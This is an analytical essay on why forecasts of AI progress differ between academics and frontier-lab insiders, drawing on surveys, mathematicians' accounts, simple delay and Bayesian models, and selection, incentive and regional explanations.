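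The median answers to three questions about an intelligence explosion have stayed the same since 2016, with about 300 people answering each in 2023. Field and colleagues found academics and frontier lab staff divided on this subject. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 didn't change researchers' opinions about it, publishing more results of the same kind may not close that divide.

More academics now discuss the subject openly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than a dozen authors with university posts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, alongside OpenAI's chief scientist and Jack Clark of Anthropic. A year earlier, academics had told Field and colleagues that there was a stigma around the subject. But people choose whether to sign a paper, so its author list can't show what the average professor thinks.

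Another year of public results did not make researchers expect AI to solve famous mathematical problems sooner. In the 2023 survey, their combined forecast for problems such as the Millennium Prize problems was 27 years, or 2050. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The surveys may have averaged answers differently, but there is no sign of a shift toward earlier dates. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, in September 2026.

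### Forecasters without inside access

Most superforecasters have no GPU cluster and no access to unreleased models. If exposure to scaling results were the main influence on forecasts, superforecasters should be among the most skeptical, and in 2025 they were. By spring 2026 they had changed their minds more than the experts had.

The LEAP survey asked its panelists twice how much AI will affect society by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average answers for people who took part both times:

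| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The difference between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in about nine months, as it should if one group started with less information and the news then reached both. The public fell further behind the experts, so publishing results doesn't help people who aren't paying attention. 74 percent of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

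On some questions the superforecasters came to expect faster progress than the experts. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They expected that by 2028 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80 percent success, while the experts expected this by 2030.

These answers count against the idea that people need inside access to forecast fast progress, because the superforecasters relied on public information. However, the three-year difference is small compared with the experts' own 50 percent range for artificial general intelligence, which ran from 2039 to 2065. Only a small share of LEAP's experts work at leading AI companies, so most of them lack inside access too. Comparing two groups of outsiders can show that access isn't necessary for an early date, but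 not whether frontier lab staff would give an even earlier one.

Past forecasts give some evidence of who was better informed. Todd, who sat on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts with outcomes over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, was higher than most, at 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but AI reached 94 percent by September 2026.

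Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks they were only slightly so. Events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Inside information could explain why they were more accurate than the other groups, but so could temperament, because people who always expect fast progress will look well informed whenever progress is fast. We would need a period of slow progress to tell the two explanations apart.

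Forecasters outside AI companies could also be accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario that one such group published in 2025, was one of the most accurate forecasts Todd looked at. Actual progress ran at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it predicted. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had previously worked at OpenAI.

### Academics who changed their minds

Daniel Litt, a mathematics professor at the University of Toronto, has been evaluating AI models for years and has a reputation as a skeptic. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, who had led the study of the compute divide. Litt's position was that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 on its own and at a cost comparable to human experts. He offered three-to-one odds, which make sense only for someone at least 75 percent sure of winning. In July 2025 he was still warning against reading too much into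 recent progress (quoted in Willison, 2025). By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

Litt said he had changed his forecast slowly over the past year. He was already testing models when he made the bet, so his skepticism didn't simply come from never having tried them. His exposure stayed high throughout, while the models improved.

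Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, describes a quicker change in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026). He gave the model open questions about sumsets, the sets of numbers you get by adding members of a given set. The mathematician Mel Nathanson had shown that sets of k whole numbers can produce every possible count of different pair sums if the numbers go up to about 2^k, and he asked whether smaller numbers would do. After 17 minutes, ChatGPT found a construction in which the numbers grow only with k squared, the best possible.

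Gowers then asked the model about sums of more than two numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had proved a result that used exponentially large numbers, and in under two hours the model reduced them to polynomial size. Rajagopal checked the argument and said he would have been very proud to find its main idea after a week or two. Gowers compared the result to a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis in combinatorics. He called his change of view "a fairly large revision" and guessed that mathematical research would be unrecognizable by 2029.

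Gowers cautioned that he didn't know how well this claim applied outside combinatorics, and that the language models he had worked with had not yet produced game-changing ideas. Like most such accounts, his is mainly about what AI can do now. A person can think more highly of today's models without expecting faster improvement, although Gowers also expected that.

In other cases, public news led people to try the models. In July 2025, several AI systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians who had dismissed AI as too error-prone then began experimenting with it and were surprised to find that it could help with new research. They could have tried earlier models but had lacked a reason to.

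People with industry experience also change their minds in response to new information, which can push forecasters in either direction. Andrej Karpathy, who used to work at OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, he tried some new coding agents and said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives this as one example of a wider swing, in which forecasts of artificial general intelligence got later during 2025 and then quickly got earlier.

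Few accounts involve early access to a private model. The closest example is a closed meeting in Berkeley in spring 2025, where 30 well-known mathematicians spent two days testing an OpenAI reasoning model on questions they had written. Ken Ono, one of the meeting's leaders, told Scientific American that some colleagues thought such models were "approaching mathematical genius". They were reacting to the models, not making a forecast, and we don't know what the 30 had expected beforehand.

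These stories also come from a selected group. Someone who tried a new model and learned nothing has little reason to write about it. Companies and journalists look for famous mathematicians who will be impressed, and mathematics is one of the areas where AI has improved fastest. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt suspected that people were misreporting how much the models helped them, partly because a new tool is fun to use. He also thought models were much less useful in algebraic geometry and number theory than in fields such as optimization, so two honest mathematicians could report opposite experiences.

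Some people knew about the new results and remained skeptical. The Schneier on Security essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (around August 2026) describes AI's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry and ten new results from OpenAI, but still concludes that AI models are "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". A lack of exposure to published results can't explain that view.

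Academics who become less skeptical about AI may also leave academia. *AI in Mathematics 2026* (2026), by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid, mentions a mathematician who won a Fields Medal and left academia for OpenAI on the same day. A later survey would count that person as working in industry.

### Is the disagreement widest on near-term questions?

Inside information should matter most for forecasts about the next few models. A researcher who watches an unreleased model being tested learns much more about AI next spring than about AI in 2050.

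The LEAP results show little sign of this pattern. In spring 2026, panelists forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The best model at the time could manage tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The groups disagreed much more about the next decade. For eight-hour tasks, the public's median date was 2037 and the experts' was 2030. Before the survey closed, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

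The economists and AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues likewise disagreed more about mid-century than about 2030. Frontier lab staff were not a separate group in either survey, so their near-term forecasts could still differ from those of other groups. The main evidence that they do is still the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity this century. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. Neither side moved much toward the other, and they expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5 percent of the gap. They disagreed about risk rather than the speed of AI progress, but the study shows that people can share the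 same information and still disagree about the distant future.

### When does a delay change a forecast?

Suppose that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months. In July 2026 the best model can do two-hour tasks, and in January 2027 it can do four-hour tasks. An insider sees each result at once, while an academic sees it six months late. In January 2027, both forecast when AI will be able to do 32-hour tasks, using

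forecast date = date of last known result + doubling time × log₂(goal / last known result)

The delay does not change the forecast. The insider starts from four hours in January 2027 and needs three more doublings, or 18 months, which gives July 2028. The academic starts from two hours in July 2026 and needs four doublings, or 24 months, which also gives July 2028.

If the academic treated the old result as current, they would count 24 months from January 2027 and arrive at January 2029. That is six months too late, but the error is no longer than the delay.

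A delay in seeing results matters more if the trend changes during the delay. Suppose the doubling time fell to three months in July 2026. By January 2027, the insider has seen a model do eight-hour tasks, while the academic has seen only two-hour tasks and still projects growth at the old rate.

| Goal | Academic's date | Insider's date, steady trend | Insider's date, faster trend | Gap after the break |
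|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | July 2028 | July 2028 | July 2027 | 1 year |
| 512 hours (about three months of work) | July 2030 | July 2030 | July 2028 | 2 years |
| 8,192 hours (about four years of work) | July 2032 | July 2032 | July 2029 | 3 years |

Six months of hidden results can therefore produce a gap of several years between the academic's forecast and the insider's. The gap is largest in years for the most distant goal, but largest relative to the time left for the nearest one. The academic expects to wait three times as long as the insider for 32-hour tasks, but only 2.2 times as long for 8,192-hour tasks.

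The gap closes six months later, when the academic learns about the eight-hour result and the faster doubling and can calculate the same dates as the insider. It stays open only if the trend changes again in the meantime or the academic dismisses the new results as a blip. If progress instead slowed in secret, the insider would forecast later dates than the academic.

The AI Futures Project, the independent group behind *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had become only slightly earlier, so a reader who heard this a few months late would have missed very little. Then, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was causing perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

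Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in even their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 percent. Although they had followed AI closely for years, information from inside one company surprised them. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, but now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

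This is the best example of exposure affecting a forecast, but METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup between 1.3x and 3x. The example also shows that a report from a trusted group with inside access can be enough to change outsiders' forecasts, even if they have no access to the model.

### How much should one private result change a belief?

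Suppose that an insider and an academic both think there is a 30 percent chance that scaling will keep delivering large gains. The insider then sees the result of a private experiment that is three times as likely if scaling will continue as it is if scaling won't. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the result is if the belief is true

The old odds are 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. Multiplying by three gives 9 to 7, which is a probability of 9/16, or about 56 percent. The academic stays at 30 percent until the company publishes the result, then can make the same calculation and reach 56 percent. Litt's odds rose by more than a factor of three when he went from giving AI at most a 25 percent chance of winning the bet to giving it more than 50 percent.

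A published success can be weaker evidence than it appears if the company ran other experiments and didn't report them. Suppose an experiment succeeds 60 percent of the time if scaling will continue and 20 percent of the time if it won't. If the company ran five such experiments and published one success without mentioning the others, the academic would know only that at least one had worked. The chance of that is 99 percent if scaling will continue and 67 percent if it won't, so the result is only about 1.5 times as likely if scaling will continue. The academic should then move from 30 to 39 percent, rather than to the 56 percent that would be justified if the company had run only one experiment and it had succeeded.

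People who have seen everything the insider saw can also disagree about how much a result means. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective in 2026, argued that one success by an internal OpenAI model might show only that the model no longer needed to be told that the problem had been solved. Nobody knew which older models could have solved it with the right prompt. A reader who accepts this will think the success was about as likely either way and will stay near 30 percent. Someone who starts at 10 percent and agrees that the result is three times likelier will move only to 25 percent.

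Private results should not make insiders more optimistic on average. In 100 hypothetical cases like the one above, each with a single experiment, scaling continues in 30. The experiment succeeds in 18 of those 30 cases and in 14 of the other 70. After a success, the insider's belief that scaling will continue rises to 18/32, or 56 percent. After a failure, it falls to 12/68, or about 18 percent. Averaged over all 100 cases, the insider's belief is 30 percent, the same as the academic's.

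For secrecy to cause a lasting gap in one direction, academics would therefore have to keep underestimating what the companies will find. Todd's comparison suggests that nearly everyone did so in 2025 and 2026, but forecasters who notice that hidden results usually turn out better than expected can adjust their next forecast.

### How large a gap could delay alone sustain?

The past changes in survey answers allow a rough estimate. Suppose that insiders see the same evidence as academics six months earlier and react to it in the same way. Then

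gap in forecast dates = length of the delay × how fast academics' dates are moving

Between 2016 and 2022, the AI authors' forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, so a six-month lead would have shifted a forecast by about one month. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, so the same lead would have shifted a forecast by more than five years. Over the whole period, the date moved 14 years in a little over seven years, so the average shift from a six-month lead would have been about one year.

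The five-year figure is probably too high even for 2022, because much of what surprised people about ChatGPT was already visible in GPT-3 and in published papers. Forecasts of nearer milestones also move less. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes one of the larger recent changes, in which Kokotajlo's date for the automation of software engineering moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. His date barely changed in the next update, so a gap caused by delayed news would mostly have closed by then.

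Seeing scaling results later than the labs do could by itself explain a gap of about a year between forecasts, or a gap of several years that lasts a few months after a big surprise. It can't explain why one person expects human-level AI in 2035 and another expects it in 2080. If a professor has read the frontier labs' published results and used their newest public models, but still expects human-level AI decades later than the labs do, they must disagree about something else.

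Some of what insiders call exposure is public information. A former frontier lab scientist told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember what models were like two and four years ago, and which arguments against further progress turned out to be false. Academics can look up the same models and arguments, so the insiders' advantage here is that they lived through the changes and talked about them every day. Another participant, at a frontier lab, found it "ironic" that academics seemed less aware of AI progress than many politicians and members of the public, who also lack computing clusters.

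The delay could become longer. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected the labs to keep a model for internal use if it could substantially speed up AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. If academics had to wait two years instead of six months, the same calculation would give an average gap of about four years. Regular reports from outside evaluators such as METR could keep the gap smaller, even if the models stayed private.

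## What else could explain the difference in forecasts?

The most likely alternative to the exposure explanation is selection, meaning that people who already expected fast progress are more likely to join a frontier lab. Financial and career interests may also influence forecasts, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Forecasts have also differed by decades between researchers who studied in different places. Finally, people who agree about what AI can do today often disagree about what it will lead to.

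### Do believers in scaling join the labs?

Researchers may choose where to work based on what they already believe about AI. Someone who thinks larger models will transform the world has a good reason to join a company that builds them, while a researcher who expects scaling to stop working soon has a reason to stay at a university and study a problem that needs only four GPUs. Their jobs then expose them to different work, but they already disagreed before that. Lab staff told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often join from academia.

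The effect could be large even if labs were not very selective. Suppose researchers' expectations follow a bell curve and labs hire at random from the more optimistic half of the field. The average lab researcher would then be about 0.8 standard deviations more optimistic than the average researcher, even without having seen any unpublished results. LEAP had too few lab employees to detect a gap of that size reliably.

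A similar gap existed before anyone had trained a large language model. In public predictions of human-level AI made since 2000, Grace (2015), *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, found that the median date from people working directly on AGI was 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. The sample was tiny, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from the others. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the gap ranged from about five years between the most optimistic members of each group to at least 60 between the least optimistic.

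Grace considered three explanations for why AGI researchers' forecasts differed. The researchers might have known more, which is an early version of the exposure explanation. They might have chosen the field because they were optimistic about it, or they might have been overconfident about their own projects. Grace couldn't tell these explanations apart because all three would produce similar data, but found it hard to imagine that the second, selection, played no part.

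AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the gap between the groups' forecasts, about two decades, as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection. That limit is far more than the year or so that a six-month delay in seeing results would typically explain, but the true effect could be much smaller.

Career records show who moves to companies, but not what they believed beforehand. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) used publications from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how likely academics were to move to industry in a given year. Researchers in deep learning, the approach that companies went on to scale up, were more likely to move, as were researchers whose work had more impact. This is consistent with selection, in which people who believed in deep learning both studied it and followed it into industry. But these researchers may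 also have moved because they needed more computing power, or because companies wanted their skills. The study had no salary data and could not separate personal preference from the need for resources.

The best test would be to ask doctoral students for forecasts before they choose a job, then ask again a year after they start. Suppose the students who later join frontier labs expect HLMI in 2034 on average, and those who stay in academia expect it in 2042. If the averages a year later are 2033 and 2042, eight years of the nine-year gap existed before anyone started work. If both groups instead start at 2042 and only the lab group moves to 2033, something about the job changed their forecasts.

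Nobody seems to have run this test. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues came closest in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They surveyed researchers in 2019, including 49 who had answered the same question about HLMI in 2016, and believed they were the first to re-survey the same AI forecasters. The 49 researchers' combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change could be due to chance, and the group is too small to study the effect of changing jobs.

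People who leave a lab keep what they learned there, yet the four former lab employees in the interviews were less sure of a clear path to automated AI research than current staff were. This counts against exposure having a lasting effect, but the sample is very small, the former employees' knowledge may have been out of date, and some may have left because they already had doubts.

### Do money and careers influence forecasts?

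Many lab employees own shares in their company, which are worth more if investors expect fast progress. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and so have to manage investors' expectations. Some of the more skeptical interviewees thought this encouraged labs to exaggerate. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, argues that insiders are worth listening to despite these incentives, because they know the most about upcoming systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

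Academics can have an incentive to be skeptical. A professor who has spent 20 years on a method could lose reputation if scaling replaced it, and academic culture rewards criticism. "If you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough," one professor said in the interviews. But academics can also benefit from excitement about AI, which attracts students and grants, so it's unclear which incentive is stronger.

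Some academics also have a financial stake in AI companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote an article on AI policy had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. Several were company cofounders. A professor who owns part of a startup may count as an academic in a survey but have much the same incentives as someone in industry.

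No study seems to have measured how much any of this changes forecasts. Field's survey gives some evidence that working in the AI industry isn't enough to make people optimistic, since industry researchers and academics had almost the same average faith in existing methods. But incentives could still matter at frontier labs, where someone with shares has much more to gain from AI hype than an engineer at an ordinary company.

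If academics were skeptical because they had invested their careers in other methods, the most senior researchers should expect the latest dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 and found no significant link between seniority and forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 2023 survey also found no significant link, but that comparison covered only about 200 people and could have missed a moderate effect.

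Researchers could test for exaggeration by comparing lab employees' public predictions with anonymous forecasts that the employees are paid to get right. If the anonymous forecasts gave much later dates, the employees would have been overstating their views in public. This test wouldn't detect people who have sincerely come to believe what benefits them. To detect that bias, researchers could compare lab staff with outside evaluators who see the same internal results but own no shares. If seeing those results explains the staff's forecasts, the two groups should make similar ones.

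### Region, seniority and subfield

Two groups can also give different forecasts because they contain different kinds of people. The clearest example is where researchers studied. In the 2016 survey, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. For China and the United States, the figures were 28 and 76 years.

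After Grace and colleagues accounted for gender, citations, seniority and the wording of the question, researchers educated in North America still expected HLMI to take nearly three times as long as those educated in Asia. Region also mattered in the 2023 survey, where people educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Citations and time in the field did not matter in either survey.

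Access to computing power is an unlikely cause, since all these researchers had published at the same conferences and many of those educated in Asia now work elsewhere. Better information also doesn't easily explain why the regional gap varied by job. In 2016 both groups thought AI would be able to replace truck drivers in a little over ten years, but for retail salespeople the Asian group said 10 years and the North American group said 20.

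The reason for the regional gap is unknown, and the interviews make it more puzzling. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mainly want to earn money from applications. That sounds more skeptical than views in Silicon Valley. But a person can expect HLMI soon without expecting AI to improve itself explosively, and people who publish at leading conferences may not share the wider public's opinions.

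Region could make universities and companies look different even if working in one or the other had no effect on forecasts. Suppose every researcher studied in either Asia or North America. Then, roughly,

apparent gap between sectors = difference in the share who studied in Asia × gap between regions

If 30 percent of academics and 50 percent of company researchers had studied in Asia, the 2016 figures would produce an apparent gap of about nine years (0.2 × 44) between the two groups' forecasts. The table shows other cases, using the 11-year gap for 2023.

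| Difference in the share who studied in Asia | Apparent gap, 2016 figures | Apparent gap, 2023 figures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 4.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 20 percentage points | 8.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 30 percentage points | 13.2 years | 3.3 years |

The same effect can also hide a real gap between academics and company researchers. If a larger share of academics than of company researchers had studied in Asia, academics as a group would look more optimistic than they would in a comparison within each region.

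The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough check, because it compared HLMI forecasts by type of workplace. Before adjustment for region, academics expected HLMI to take about 9 percent longer than other researchers did. After adjustment for region, question wording and several other factors, the figure rose to 19 percent. Differences in the make-up of the groups may therefore have hidden part of a gap rather than created one.

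But neither figure is statistically significant. The 95 percent range for the second runs from 16 percent shorter to 69 percent longer, so for an event 40 years away, academics' dates could be anywhere from six years earlier to 27 years later. Zhang and colleagues also warn that none of the significant results in this analysis, including the one for region, would remain significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. They report that researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI to take 49 percent less time than those educated in North America, but their coefficients imply a little under 40 percent.

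Research topics seem to matter less than region, unless the topic is AGI. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Walsh suspected that experts who don't focus on AGI would be more cautious. Only 29 of the 170 respondents to an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom were among the 100 most-cited AI authors. In Walsh's survey, the median date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. The most comparable figure from the 2016 survey of machine learning authors was 2057.

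Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one characteristic. Its respondents came from a philosophy conference, two AGI conferences, a Greek professional association and a list of highly cited authors. The highly cited authors were older than average and often American, while the people at the AGI conferences were committed to building general intelligence. If these groups disagree, the cause could be age, country or prior belief.

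Surveys can also omit whole fields. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the 2023 survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. If people at those conferences are more skeptical and mostly work at universities, including them would make academics look more skeptical even if no one's exposure changed.

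AI safety researchers could have a similar effect on the average for AI companies, since they had much more faith in existing methods than the other groups in Field's survey. Suppose a quarter of a sample of lab staff work on safety and rate those methods 3.57 out of 5, as the safety researchers did, while the rest rate them 2.29, as industry researchers did. The sample's average would be 2.61, above the academics' 2.40, even though most of the lab staff in it were slightly less optimistic than academics.

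Field and colleagues found 10 of their 25 interview participants through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from a training program for AI safety researchers. If many of the lab staff were recruited that way, part of the divide may be between people who work on safety and people who don't.

### Can people draw different conclusions from the same facts?

Some academics accept the evidence from scaling and still expect slow change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that there are separate delays in inventing better AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt the products. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and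 reorganize work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period.

They also argue that AI can learn some things only by trying them in the real world, where experiments take time and mistakes can hurt people. For example, more computing power doesn't make a clinical trial finish much sooner.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people already use chatbots in professional work without waiting for their institutions to adapt. More importantly, it argued, AI research happens largely on computers inside the companies, so a lab could automate it without persuading hospitals or factories to change. The resulting systems might then overcome obstacles that slowed earlier technologies.

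Members of the two groups later wrote an essay together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would probably soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, and that truly general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They still disagreed about how likely it was to arrive that soon. Another high benchmark score would therefore do little to settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor already expected it. Evidence that AI had greatly sped up a lab's research, despite limits on computing power and experiments, would be much more relevant.

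Expecting slow adoption shouldn't affect anyone's forecast date for HLMI, though, because respondents to the 2023 survey were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues suggest that some people may have ignored this instruction on the separate question about automating every occupation, which could be one reason those dates were so much later than the HLMI dates.

Researchers also disagree about what limits AI research. Limited computing power came up in 11 of the 25 interviews, and Field and colleagues report that some participants considered it an engineering problem while others thought it could prevent explosive growth. A lab scientist argued that progress depends on whether a model can judge its own answers, since people would then no longer need to check its work. A doctoral student thought judging research ideas would remain extremely hard for AI. They were describing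 much the same ability, and we can't tell which of them is right from a scaling curve for prediction error.

Researchers also disagree about what caused past progress in AI. The 2023 survey asked them how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much research effort, funding, growth in data, improvement in algorithms or decline in the cost of computing. Answers varied widely for all five. Someone who thinks cheaper computing caused most of the progress will forecast a different future from someone who credits better algorithms.

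Beliefs about the next few years may also have little influence on beliefs about HLMI. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when people expected HLMI and when they expected narrower milestones. If these beliefs are separate, someone who sees an unreleased model pass a milestone early might not change their HLMI forecast. But the answers were noisy enough that the survey could have missed a moderate correlation.

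Some academics may not have come across the arguments for fast progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, most of the forecasting literature appears on research organizations' blogs, online forums and prediction markets, not in academic journals. A professor who mainly reads peer-reviewed work could miss it. Like the computing gap, this would leave academics with less information, but giving them more GPUs wouldn't fix it.

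Researchers may not look for such arguments if they don't realize how much their colleagues disagree. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reported that more than half of respondents in 2016 thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. In 2023 the figure was still 44 percent, even though the forecasts ranged over many decades.

### Researchers who don't fit the pattern

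Some people with plenty of computing power are also skeptical. Yann LeCun led AI research at Meta for years while also a professor at New York University, and he has long argued that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. He had access to one of the largest computing budgets in the world, so a lack of exposure to large-scale computing is unlikely to explain his view.

Other researchers expect fast progress even though they don't work at a lab. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, said in 2023 that he had come to expect human-level AI within about five to 20 years. In the interviews, the professor who described academia's culture of criticism had not become a skeptic by working in it, and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

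The exposure explanation is about averages, so a few exceptions don't disprove it. Exposure could make everyone somewhat more optimistic and still leave large differences between individuals. But people can also believe that academics lack information without expecting an explosion. The lab scientist who found it "ironic" that academics seemed less informed than many politicians also told Field and colleagues that the automation of AI research would be "much more gradual" than people imagine.
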